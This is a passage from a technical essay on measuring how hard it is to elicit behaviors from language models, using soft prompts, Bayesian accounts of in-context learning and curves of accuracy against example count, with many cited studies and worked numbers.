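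Vector counts are not comparable between models of different width. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many numbers as one for Pythia-160M and removed about twelve times as many bits. Capacity can also differ between models of equal width. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the first study measured almost three times the capacity in the Llama model. The later result for Pythia-1.4B suggests that much of that difference came from training.

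One improvement would be to round the trained vectors as coarsely as possible while the behavior still passes its threshold, then count the remaining bits. The count would be an upper bound in a unit that doesn't depend on width.

### What a prefix can do to attention

The frozen weights do all the computation, so a soft prompt's storage capacity doesn't determine which behaviors it can produce. In an attention layer, each position's output is an average of the values at the positions it can attend to, weighted by attention shares that add up to 1.

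Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when we add one trained position in front of the text. If position i gives the prefix a share aᵢ of its attention, the share that it gives to another position j changes from Aᵢⱼ to

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word, 30% to another and 10% to a third. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio. The layer's output changes from tᵢ to

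t′ᵢ = aᵢ v + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

where v is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix and not on the text. The prefix can only pull the output toward v. A prefix of n positions can pull it toward mixtures of n such vectors. Ordinary prompts face the same limit in the first layer, since their tokens also come before the text.

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with a single attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a one-position prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

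Another small model was trained on four tasks without being told which one to do. The tasks were sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each number and adding 2 to each number. The model did each task about a quarter of the time. With a one-position prefix, it did any chosen task 90% to 98% of the time. The model had already learned all four tasks, so the prefix only had to select one.

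A prefix could also combine learned skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-position prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, which the model had never seen as a single task. The same method reached only 1% on replacing each number with its count in the list. In a four-layer model with the same training, a small trained change to the weights reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values got 0%. So the prefix didn't fail just because it had too few values to train.

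These are toy models, and the rule about ratios is exact only for a single layer whose inputs from the text stay the same. In later layers, the prefix has already changed those inputs, so the attention ratios can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed badly. It therefore rejects fixed attention as the explanation for prefix tuning's poor results. The changed patterns fit the formula, since taking attention away from the text is itself a change in the pattern. But the finding means we can't use the one-layer result alone to predict which behaviors prompts will fail to produce in a large model.

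For some tasks, adding more vectors to a soft prompt provably doesn't help. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn with any soft prompt. The examples share a token, and the prompt affects that token in closely related ways in both, so the prompt can't change the two outputs independently. Relative to that model, the behavior has infinite prompt complexity despite consisting of only two examples.

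### Networks that a soft prompt can program completely

The limits largely disappear if we can choose the frozen weights. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer that can produce any sequence of N tokens from one vector. Each of the vector's N numbers encodes one token, and the network outputs the tokens in order. They designed another transformer in which one vector specifies a one-token reply to every possible one-token input. With V tokens in the vocabulary, there are Vⱽ possible sets of replies, but a one-token text prompt can select at most V of them. Both networks use the vector as a lookup table, so they don't need new patterns of attention over the text.

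Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, extended the idea to continuous functions. A single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any such function to any precision, given the right prefix. Approximating functions that turn one sequence into another takes a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. Petrov et al. also derive bounds on the prefix length needed for a given precision.

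The weights don't even have to be special. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for one attention layer with random weights. They make it imitate a standard statistical method that estimates a function at a point x by averaging its known values at stored points xⱼ. Each stored value gets a weight proportional to

exp(−|x − xⱼ|² / 2h²)

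so nearby points count most, and h sets how quickly the weights fall off. Multiplying out the square gives a term in x·xⱼ, a term that depends only on xⱼ, and a term that depends only on x. The last one is the same for every stored point and disappears when we make the weights add up to 1. The other two have the same form as an attention score, so each vector in the soft prompt can act as one stored point. Hsu and Lai find the vectors by solving linear equations that match the scores to these weights.

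This explains why the prompts may have to be long. If the inputs vary in m independent ways, halving the distance between stored points takes 2ᵐ times as many points, or 1,024 times as many when m is 10. Hsu and Lai also find a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network, so the prompt length needed for a given function isn't fixed, even on this type of network.

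The upper bound on the number of prompt tokens also depends on the architecture. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that replacing one simple function in a constructed transformer's first layer greatly reduces this bound. Such bounds therefore apply to particular constructions and can't be used to estimate prompt lengths for a trained language model. In both a random network and Qiu and colleagues' hand-built transformer, the prompt has to supply the entire function.

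### Coins that a prompt can and can't imitate

A model's training also limits what a prompt can make it do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from the result that a network trained to predict sequences from many tasks approaches the Bayesian predictor for that mixture of tasks. A prompt then acts as evidence about which task the sequence comes from. It can make one task in the mixture almost certain, but it can't raise the probability of a task whose prior probability is zero.

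The predictor in Wenliang and colleagues' experiment models only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. After a prompt of five heads and five tails, it gives heads a 59.8% probability on the next flip, so it seems to imitate a 60% coin. But the prompt can't make it keep imitating that coin. After 20 more flips from a real 60% coin, with 12 heads and 8 tails, the odds on the 70% coin rise from about 4:1 to over 5,000:1, and the predictor gives heads a 70% probability.

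Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the Bayesian predictor gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

We can make this predictor treat every new sequence as coming from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by showing it a long sequence with 20% heads. After 20 heads and 80 tails, it predicts a 20.6% chance of heads, and a few more flips barely change that. The prediction changes more easily after a short prompt. One head and five tails give 25%, and if two of the next three flips are heads, the prediction rises to 36%.

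Now suppose each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both coins equally likely. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and predicts 80% after 8 heads in 10 flips. After the same flips, the network's Bayesian counterpart predicts 75% without a prompt. A prompt of three heads and three tails lowers that to 67%, because it makes the counterpart start with most of its probability near 50%. An uneven prompt favors one of the two coins at the expense of the other. Any sequence of flips gives the counterpart a distribution with a single peak, so no prompt made of flips can produce separate peaks at 20% and 80%.

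The experiments matched this analysis. Genewein and colleagues trained six-vector soft prompts for a one-layer transformer and for an LSTM, an older type of network. For the 20% coin, the soft prompts matched the ideal predictor, while none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts did. For the mixture of two coins, soft prompts improved the predictions but never matched the ideal predictor. Using 25 vectors instead of six didn't close the gap, but training all of the weights did.

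So adding vectors helps with some targets and not others, depending on what the training data contained. A coin with a 37% chance of heads isn't new to a predictor trained on biases across the whole range, even if it never saw that exact bias. It is much harder to say what counts as new for a language model. A prompt written in language can also state that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, which a sequence of coin flips can't. If the training data included such statements followed by matching sequences, then using them is one of the tasks in the training mixture. The two-coin result therefore doesn't show that a language model can't follow an instruction to consider only two possibilities.

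### Exploiting the network or eliciting what it learned

The Bayesian account doesn't fully cover soft prompts, because a trained vector isn't a kind of evidence the model has ever seen. In 2023, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warned against interpreting soft prompts as text and suggested that they could be used to manipulate deployed models. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), this space probably behaves strangely because a model sees only the embeddings of actual tokens in training, so it learns nothing about the gaps between them.

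Reading a soft prompt as the words nearest to its vectors gives nonsense. For a soft prompt that makes a model answer concisely, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean among the nearest tokens, none of them close to the vectors. So a soft prompt might produce a behavior by exploiting accidental properties of the network, in which case we could infer little from the number of vectors about what the model had learned.

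The most direct evidence for this concern comes from a transformer with random weights, for which Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts. Six vectors were enough to make it predict almost as well as the ideal predictor, both for random coins and for the mixture of two coins, so a low vector count on these tasks didn't require the transformer to have learned anything beforehand. Its predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used in training the prompt, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

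Nordby replies to Bailey and colleagues that exploitation is the goal, and that he wants to use everything the model's input interface allows. This is a good answer for an evaluator looking for a worst case, since a search that exploits the network as hard as possible is less likely to miss something a user could find. It is less convincing as a defense of using the vector count to measure how natural a behavior is, because a single vector may work only through an accident of the weights.

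Unfamiliar vectors can still bring out skills the model already has. The concise answers above are in normal language, which the model must have learned from its training data, since a few vectors can't contain it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which trained prefixes to extract information from GPT-2, provides some evidence that this is common outside toy tasks. On the pretrained model, the prefixes did as well as or better than separate classifiers trained on its activations, but on a randomly initialized copy they did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

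The same control would make vector counts more informative. If a trained model reaches a threshold with four vectors and an untrained copy can't reach it with 64, the training probably supplied most of the behavior. If both need four, the count mostly reflects what the architecture lets an optimizer do. Testing the prompts on longer or different inputs would also help, since the untrained transformer succeeded with coins only up to slightly beyond the length on which its prompt was trained.

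## How many examples a Bayesian learner needs

A worked example is ordinary text, so it is less likely than a trained vector to produce a behavior through a quirk of the network. The number of examples a behavior needs could therefore be a better guide to what the model has learned. For the weighted coin, the number of flips needed depended on the coin's prior probability and on how much evidence each flip supplied. The same calculation applies to a language model if we treat its training text as a mixture of tasks.

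### Recognizing a task from examples

GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after two lines that give the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, even though nobody trained it on lists of this kind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A Wikipedia biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts biographies well has to infer from the first few words that the text is a biography. The examples in a prompt similarly help the model infer what kind of text it is continuing.

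In their account, each pretraining document comes from a process that first draws a task θ with prior probability P(θ) and then generates text typical of that task. A model that fits this mixture exactly makes the prediction

P(output | prompt) = Σ_θ P(output | prompt, θ) · P(θ | prompt)

This is the Bayesian predictor from the coin example, with tasks in place of coins. As examples accumulate, the posterior P(θ | prompt) concentrates on the task they share, and the prediction approaches that of a model that knew the task from the start.

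The proof assumes that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly and that the task in the prompt is one of the pretraining tasks. Each task must be a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. The separator between examples, such as a line break, also can't be much more typical of one task than of another.

A prompt doesn't look like pretraining text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each new example begins with an improbable step, which may by chance favor the wrong task. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity, if one example gives more evidence against each wrong task than this mismatch can give for it. Longer examples help because the mismatch occurs once per example, while every additional token can add evidence.

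Experiments with small networks and artificial text tested the Bayesian account, using five tasks and about 10 million training tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, except when the training text had only one task or the prompts came from tasks outside the training mixture. In a variant with twelve tasks, the model did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as the number grew. A model can therefore reach the threshold for a behavior with no examples and miss it with one or two, so a reported example count should be accompanied by the scores at other counts.

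The number of examples needed also depends on the network. A small LSTM and a transformer three times its size predicted the training text about equally well, but with 64 examples the LSTM scored 95.8% and the transformer 81.2%.

### The prior deficit and the evidence per example

Suppose a model has to decide between a target task T and a rival R, and the examples x₁ … xₙ are independent once we know the task. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

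log₂ [P(T | x₁ … xₙ) / P(R | x₁ … xₙ)] = log₂ [P(T) / P(R)] + Σ log₂ [P(xᵢ | T) / P(xᵢ | R)]

The first term on the right is negative if the target starts out less likely than its rival. Its size is the prior deficit, in bits. Each example then adds or subtracts some evidence. The average amount that an example of T adds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of R from T:

KL(T‖R) = Σ_x P(x | T) · log₂ [P(x | T) / P(x | R)]

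It is zero if the two tasks produce each example with the same probability, and positive otherwise. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses it to measure how well separated different types of task are.

Each head adds 0.85 bits of evidence for the weighted coin over the fair one, and each tail subtracts 2.32. Flips of the weighted coin add an average of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits each, so overcoming the 6.6-bit deficit takes about 13 typical flips. The run of eight heads needed fewer flips because it contained no tails.

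In general, the number of examples needed is roughly

n ≈ (prior deficit + g) / KL(T‖R)

where g is the logarithm of the odds we want to reach. It is 0 for even odds and log₂ 99, or 6.6, for a probability of 99%.

Now take two behaviors, and suppose that in each case a single rival has the rest of the prior probability.

| | Prior probability | Evidence per example | Examples for even odds | Examples for 99% |
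|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 2⁻²⁰ | 2.5 bits | 8 | 11 |
| Behavior B | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 bits | 20 | 34 |

Behavior B starts out about a thousand times as likely as A, yet it needs around three times as many examples to reach 99%. Ranking the two by example count would make B the more complex behavior, the opposite of ranking them by prior probability. Example count can't measure complexity unless we also know how much evidence each example supplies.

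The table assumes that every example provides the average amount of evidence. In practice the amount varies, and for the weighted coin it varies a lot. After 13 flips, the total evidence averages 6.9 bits, with a standard deviation of 3.4 bits, so any measured count should be an average over many sets of examples. If there are several rivals, the learner has to rule out each of them, and the slowest to rule out may be one with a modest prior that behaves almost like the target.

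The mismatch between prompts and ordinary text can increase the number of examples needed. If it removed up to one bit of evidence per example, A would still gain at least 1.5 bits per example on average and would reach even odds after at most about 14 examples. For B, the mismatch could outweigh the evidence, so B would no longer be guaranteed to reach even odds.

### Why some examples supply little evidence

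Each example provides little evidence when the target and its rival usually produce the same output. If the examples come from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the rival is a 61% coin, each flip provides about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average. A learner that starts at even odds needs about 22,000 flips to become 99% confident in the 60% coin. Yet "60%" and "61%" take the same number of characters to write. Halving the gap between two coins this similar cuts the evidence per flip to about a quarter, so one more binary digit of precision takes roughly four times as many examples. Examples provide no evidence when the target and its rival produce the same output every time, as a truthful model and a grader-pleasing one do on questions where the grader is right.

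A predictor doesn't always have to identify the task, though. If it confuses the 60% coin with the 61% coin, its forecasts are off by at most one percentage point. Similarly, Xie and colleagues prove that when a predictor can't use the examples to tell tasks apart, its extra error shrinks as the examples get longer, because the remaining candidates lead to similar predictions. A behavior can therefore need 22,000 examples or only a handful, depending on its score threshold.

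The choice of examples also matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this with prompts that paired countries with sports, or companies with people such as their founders. One pool of ten pairs fitted several possible rules, while the other pointed more clearly to one. With two, four or eight examples, accuracy was consistently higher for the clearer pool, and the gap generally widened as examples were added. The formula predicts this because differences in evidence per example add up.

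The number of examples a behavior needs can therefore mean either the size of the smallest sufficient set or the number of typical examples required. The smallest set is more like the shortest prompt, and a search for it would favor unusually revealing examples, such as the run of eight heads. The number of typical examples is larger but easier to estimate.

### A guarantee for a finite number of examples

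Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a bound for a finite number of examples. They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning standard, which requires the model's error rate to be within ε of the lowest possible one with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. Like Xie and colleagues, they assume the pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, but the tasks don't have to be hidden Markov models, and the model may fit the mixture imperfectly.

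They assume that every task has a prior of at least c₃ and that every token always has a probability above c₂. A third constant, c₁, measures how nearly independent the texts on either side of a separator are, and equals 1 if they are fully independent. In the proof, the number of examples k has to satisfy

k ≥ 2 log(1/η) / [KL_min − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂))]

where KL_min is the divergence from the closest rival and η is how unlikely the examples must become under each rival compared with the true task. The required η is proportional to c₃, so halving the smallest prior adds one bit to log(1/η). This has the same shape as the simple formula, with the prior deficit on top and the evidence per example, less a penalty for mismatch, underneath.

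The bound is very loose as a numerical estimate. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/128,000, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. The penalty is then more than 135 bits. The guarantee applies only if each example supplies more evidence than that, and examples of behaviors A and B supply far less. The proof also has a second condition on k, which limits the effect of chance variation in the examples. Under its assumptions, this condition requires at least 48 examples at 95% confidence, however different the tasks are. The bound does show that the required number of examples grows slowly as the prior falls.

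The guarantee holds even if someone randomly flips the labels in the examples, because the inputs can also reveal the task. A list of film reviews suggests sentiment classification even if the labels are wrong, and Wies and colleagues cite experiments in which random labels barely hurt performance. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. For a complexity measure, this means some of the evidence in an example may have nothing to do with how the behavior maps inputs to outputs. Only the labels can distinguish two behaviors that share the same inputs, such as labeling reviews correctly and labeling them the wrong way round.

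### What an instruction is worth in examples

An instruction is also evidence about the task, and one sentence can provide far more evidence than a typical example. Suppose each behavior has an instruction that makes it 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. The instruction for A provides about 23 bits and replaces nine examples. The instruction for B provides only 13 bits but replaces 26 examples, because each example of B provides so little evidence. To get from 90% to 99%, A then needs two more examples and B needs seven.

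Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, define the effective sample size of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce a predictor's error as much as the description does. They calculate it for a task in which five unknown weights determine how five random inputs produce a noisy output. The ideal predictor starts with little information about the weights, and each example consists of one set of inputs and the resulting output.

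| Description of the weights | Worth before any examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and always right | 106 examples | 103 examples |
| Equally precise, but with a 10% chance of belonging to another task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Precise and right, but covering only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A precise description loses most of its value if it has a small chance of being wrong and there are no examples to check it against. Examples restore much of that value by showing whether the description fits. They also improve the partial description by gradually filling in the two weights it leaves out. So an instruction isn't worth a fixed number of examples, even to an ideal predictor, and a prompt that combines the two can do much better than either alone.

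A language model may also fail to use the information in an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to estimate the mean of a list of numbers and gave them a precise prior for it in one sentence. That sentence was worth about 35 examples to an ideal predictor. None of the five models run without reasoning got a third of that value. With reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemma 4 31B got all of it. The value of an instruction therefore depends on whether the model is allowed to reason before answering, and any reported measurement has to state this.

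The two channels also differ in how much the model learns per token. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 100 or 150 worked examples with explanations and had it summarize the lessons from them. They then tested the model with this summary and two examples to show the format. The table gives averages over eight reasoning tasks.

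| Prompt | Input tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 2,334 | 87.1% |
| 100 or 150 examples | 42,461 | 91.0% |
| Written summary and 2 examples | 2,036 | 90.0% |

Using the summary lowered performance by one percentage point and cut the input to about a twentieth of its size. The researchers chose tasks on which many examples work better than a few, so the saving did not come simply from removing useless examples. Most of the summaries also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, another company's model, which suggests that they work because of their meaning rather than a quirk of GPT-4.1.

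The summary did worst on a task where the model had to say what a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if logic doesn't settle it. The summary encouraged the model to use common sense, which led it to answer confidently when "ambiguous" was correct. After Honda and colleagues removed that advice and told the model not to use world knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The first summary's accuracy therefore underestimated how well a short text could do.

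Any sufficient set of examples is itself a text prompt, so a behavior's prompt complexity can't exceed the total length of the set. Prompt complexity is a less useful guide to the number of examples needed, because examples differ so much in length. Honda and colleagues note that 1,000 examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, take around 45,000 tokens (about 45 each), while 150 of their reasoning examples can take 70,000 (more than 450 each).

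### Prior probability and description length

If we assume that prior probability is 2 to the minus complexity, an objective ten bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times as likely. This assumption holds by definition if we take the complexity of T relative to the model to be its code length, −log₂ P(T). Behavior A then has a complexity of 20 bits and B has 10.

For an exact Bayesian predictor, there is a way to measure this quantity that doesn't depend on how informative the examples are. We add up the code lengths of the examples, each given the ones before it, and subtract what they would cost a predictor that knew the task from the start. The difference is

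log₂ [P(T | x₁ … xₙ) / P(T)]

which approaches −log₂ P(T) as the task becomes certain. The total is about 20 bits for A and 10 for B, although B takes more examples to get there. It also limits the number of mistakes. If each input has one right answer and the inputs are the same for every task, a wrong top answer means that the right one had a probability of at most 1/2, which costs at least one bit. The predictor can then make at most 20 mistakes on A and 10 on B. How closely real models follow such a predictor is an empirical question.

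A likely task has a small −log₂ P(T), but its description in another language may still be long. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) studies a setting where probability and description length are related. The training documents come from a grammar that combines simple operations, such as looking up a country's capital or repeating a step for each item in a list. The description length D of a document's structure is the number of steps the grammar takes to build it, and the structure's probability is at least e^(−ρD) for some constant ρ.

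They prove that an ideal predictor's total errors, summed over prompts with increasing numbers of examples, are at most proportional to R + D. Here D is now the description length of the task, and R measures how hard it is for the grammar to express repetition. If R stays small, the predictor makes few errors in total on a task with a short description. Unlike Xie and colleagues' fixed list of tasks, the grammar also covers new combinations of familiar operations. In experiments with small transformers trained on text from such a grammar, tasks with longer descriptions tended to need longer prompts.

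The inequality means that a structure with a short description can't be too rare, but one with a long description can still be common if the grammar often produces it. Similarly, in ordinary text, millions of web pages may share a long legal notice, while a rule that takes five words to state may hardly ever appear.

Shift ciphers separate frequency from simplicity especially well. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Online forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) estimates that rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2. The instructions for the two ciphers differ by one word. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts ciphers that require more steps as more complex, so rot-2 is simpler by that standard.

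GPT-4 nevertheless decoded at least half of the rot-13 messages correctly but only 2% of the rot-2 messages. It also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which are common too, and scored below 3% on every other shift. Sorting shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where the two directions are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.

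The model probably did worse on the rarer cipher, rot-2, because it had seen too little of it to learn to carry it out. A lower prior can't explain these results by itself, since a factor of 60 is only about six bits, and every prompt named the shift and gave an example, so the model had little to infer about which cipher to use. Rarity can therefore make a behavior hard to bring out both by lowering the prior, which a few more examples can offset, and by leaving the skill poorly learned, in which case the prompt may need to spell out the procedure.

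In reasoning models, part of this difference shows up in computation instead of accuracy. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the comparisons with OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from words' first letters with 100% accuracy and handled the rarer variant with 99.9% accuracy, but it used more thinking tokens on the rarer one. A measure that counts only the prompt would miss these extra tokens, while Pass's penalty for thinking tokens would include them.

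A short instruction that reliably specifies a task still implies a high prior for that task, but the converse need not hold. In the latent-task account, a task's prior is at least the probability that a document begins with a given instruction, multiplied by the probability of the task given that instruction. If an instruction has a code length of 48 bits under the model and makes the task 90% likely, the task's prior deficit is therefore at most about 48 bits. At 2.5 bits per example, the learner needs at most about 20 examples to reach even odds against a single rival, but at 0.5 bits it could need nearly 100. It could need even more if documents of this kind nearly always open with an instruction, because a prompt that contains only examples would then be unusual for the task.

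## Measured curves of performance against number of examples

If each example provides roughly the same amount of evidence, the probability of the target answer should stay low at first, rise steeply around 50%, and then level off. Researchers test this by measuring the curve of this probability against the number of examples, from zero up to hundreds or thousands.

A single long prompt can provide a whole curve. The token probabilities for a prompt with 100 worked examples give the probability of the first answer after no examples, the second answer after one, and so on. One such curve is jagged because some answers are easier than others, so researchers combine many. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used 50 prompts, each long enough to fill the context window, for every combination of model and dataset. They ignored the last tenth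 of the window because many models did worse there.

A probability curve can start rising long before an accuracy curve does. Suppose examples raise the probability of the target answer from 1% to 40% while a rival answer stays at 50%. Under deterministic decoding, the model still gives the rival answer every time, so its accuracy doesn't change. Probabilities are better for fitting a formula, though accuracy is closer to what a user would see.

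### When more examples help and when they hurt

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for about 45 sentence pairs from MNLI, while GPT-4o's holds 128,000. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) was one of the first studies to use larger context windows to give models many more examples. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), it and similar work found that models can do substantially better on various tasks with hundreds or thousands of examples than with a few.

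Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that performance kept rising into the thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of possible labels. This makes sense, because ten examples can illustrate at most ten of 100 labels. They also concluded that the gains don't come from processing many examples together. Perhaps each new example helps mainly with the test inputs that resemble it. If so, the number of examples would measure how varied the inputs are rather than how unlikely the task was to begin with.

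*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models can learn altered rules of arithmetic from examples. A model that ignores the examples and does ordinary arithmetic scores about 20%, because the usual answer is sometimes still right. The table gives average accuracy for four versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, general | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
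| 1.5 billion parameters, math | 19.7% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, general | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, math | 19.6% | 25.3% | 20.4% |

The small models learned almost nothing. The larger math model improved with eight examples but lost nearly all of that gain by 64 examples. A strong prior for ordinary arithmetic could explain why the math model learned more slowly than the general model, but not why it then got worse, since more evidence for the altered rule shouldn't make an ideal learner less accurate on average.

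Several other curves eventually decline. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that Gemini models leveled off at around 10 examples on algebra problems and usually did worse beyond 50. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model improved and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. A 14-billion-parameter model held up better than one with 7 billion. Honda and colleagues found that going from 8 examples to 250 or more brought no improvement on three math and science tests, and that the longer prompts led to more formatting mistakes in the answers. They think the models could already solve such problems from pretraining, so the examples added little.

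Part of the problem may be inherent to in-context learning. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with the best possible Bayesian estimator in simplified settings. The transformers used their first examples about as efficiently as the estimator did, but became much less efficient in long contexts. So a real model may need many more than 1,000 examples to learn a behavior that an ideal learner would learn from 1,000, or may never learn it.

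### Formulas for the curve

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas. The simplest is a power law, which Anil and colleagues had fitted to such curves in 2024. It describes the loss, or code length, of the target answer after n examples:

L(n) = C · n^(−α) + L_min

Here L_min is the loss that remains however many examples the prompt contains, C sets the amount of loss that examples can remove, and α sets how quickly that amount shrinks as the number of examples grows. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the removable loss. The formula has no flat stretch at the start, so it suits behaviors that improve right away. Two variants, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, level off at both ends. None of the three comes from an account of what the model is inferring, so their constants are hard to interpret.

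The fourth formula treats the model as a Bayesian learner that weighs the target task against an alternative:

p(n) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

The priors of the target and the alternative are ρ₊ and ρ₋. P₊ is the probability of the correct answer if the target task is in force, and P₋ is its probability under the alternative. K is the learning efficiency. It allows an example to count for more or less than one full update, since examples have many tokens and vary in how informative they are. The formula looks complicated, but it is only an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how likely each task is after n examples. The log odds on the target are

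log₂(ρ₊/ρ₋) + n · K · log₂(P₊/P₋)

so each example supplies K · log₂(P₊/P₋) bits of evidence, and the example count is again the prior deficit divided by the evidence per example.

Suppose the target has a prior of 0.1%, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.1 and K is 0.1. The deficit is about 10 bits, and each example supplies about 0.32 bits. The probability of the target answer is 10% with no examples, 16% with 20, 44% with 30, 79% with 40 and 89% with 50. Most of the rise happens between 20 and 40 examples, while the first 20 add only about 6 percentage points.

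Cutting the prior to a tenth of its value moves the whole curve about ten examples to the right without changing its shape. Halving K stretches the curve, so every level takes twice as many examples to reach. In principle, we can therefore tell from the curve whether training made a behavior less likely at the start or made examples of it less effective. This requires measuring most of the curve, because if the probability is still near its starting value when the context window runs out, a very low prior and a very low K fit the data about equally well.

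Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula in which later examples supply less evidence than earlier ones. The log odds after N examples are

b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b is the prior log odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how fast its value declines. With α at 0, every example counts equally, as in Arora and colleagues' formula. For a behavior with b below zero, the number of examples needed for even odds is

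N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the prior deficit quadruples the number of examples needed. A behavior that needs 40 examples then has only twice the deficit of one that needs 10, if their examples are equally informative. Example counts would exaggerate differences in complexity, and we would have to estimate α before converting the counts to bits.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, with up to 128 examples. The target persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't score well by always agreeing. They combined examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its answers in some direction. They treat steering as a change in the prior, so it should add a constant to the log odds.

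On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of N* correlated with the measured values at 0.97. This is good evidence that the starting odds and the evidence from examples add up as the formula assumes, at least for these tasks and moderate steering. But the test covered new steering strengths, so it doesn't show whether a fit to the first ten examples would predict the probabilities for the next hundred.

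### Predicting a curve from its beginning

Arora and colleagues ran that kind of test on small networks with GPT-2's architecture, trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, which came in equal amounts from five hidden Markov models. Only networks with at least three layers learned from examples. When they fitted whole curves, all four formulas had an average error of slightly under 3% of the average probability. They then fitted only the beginning of each curve and predicted the rest. The table gives the error on the predicted part, averaged over five network sizes.

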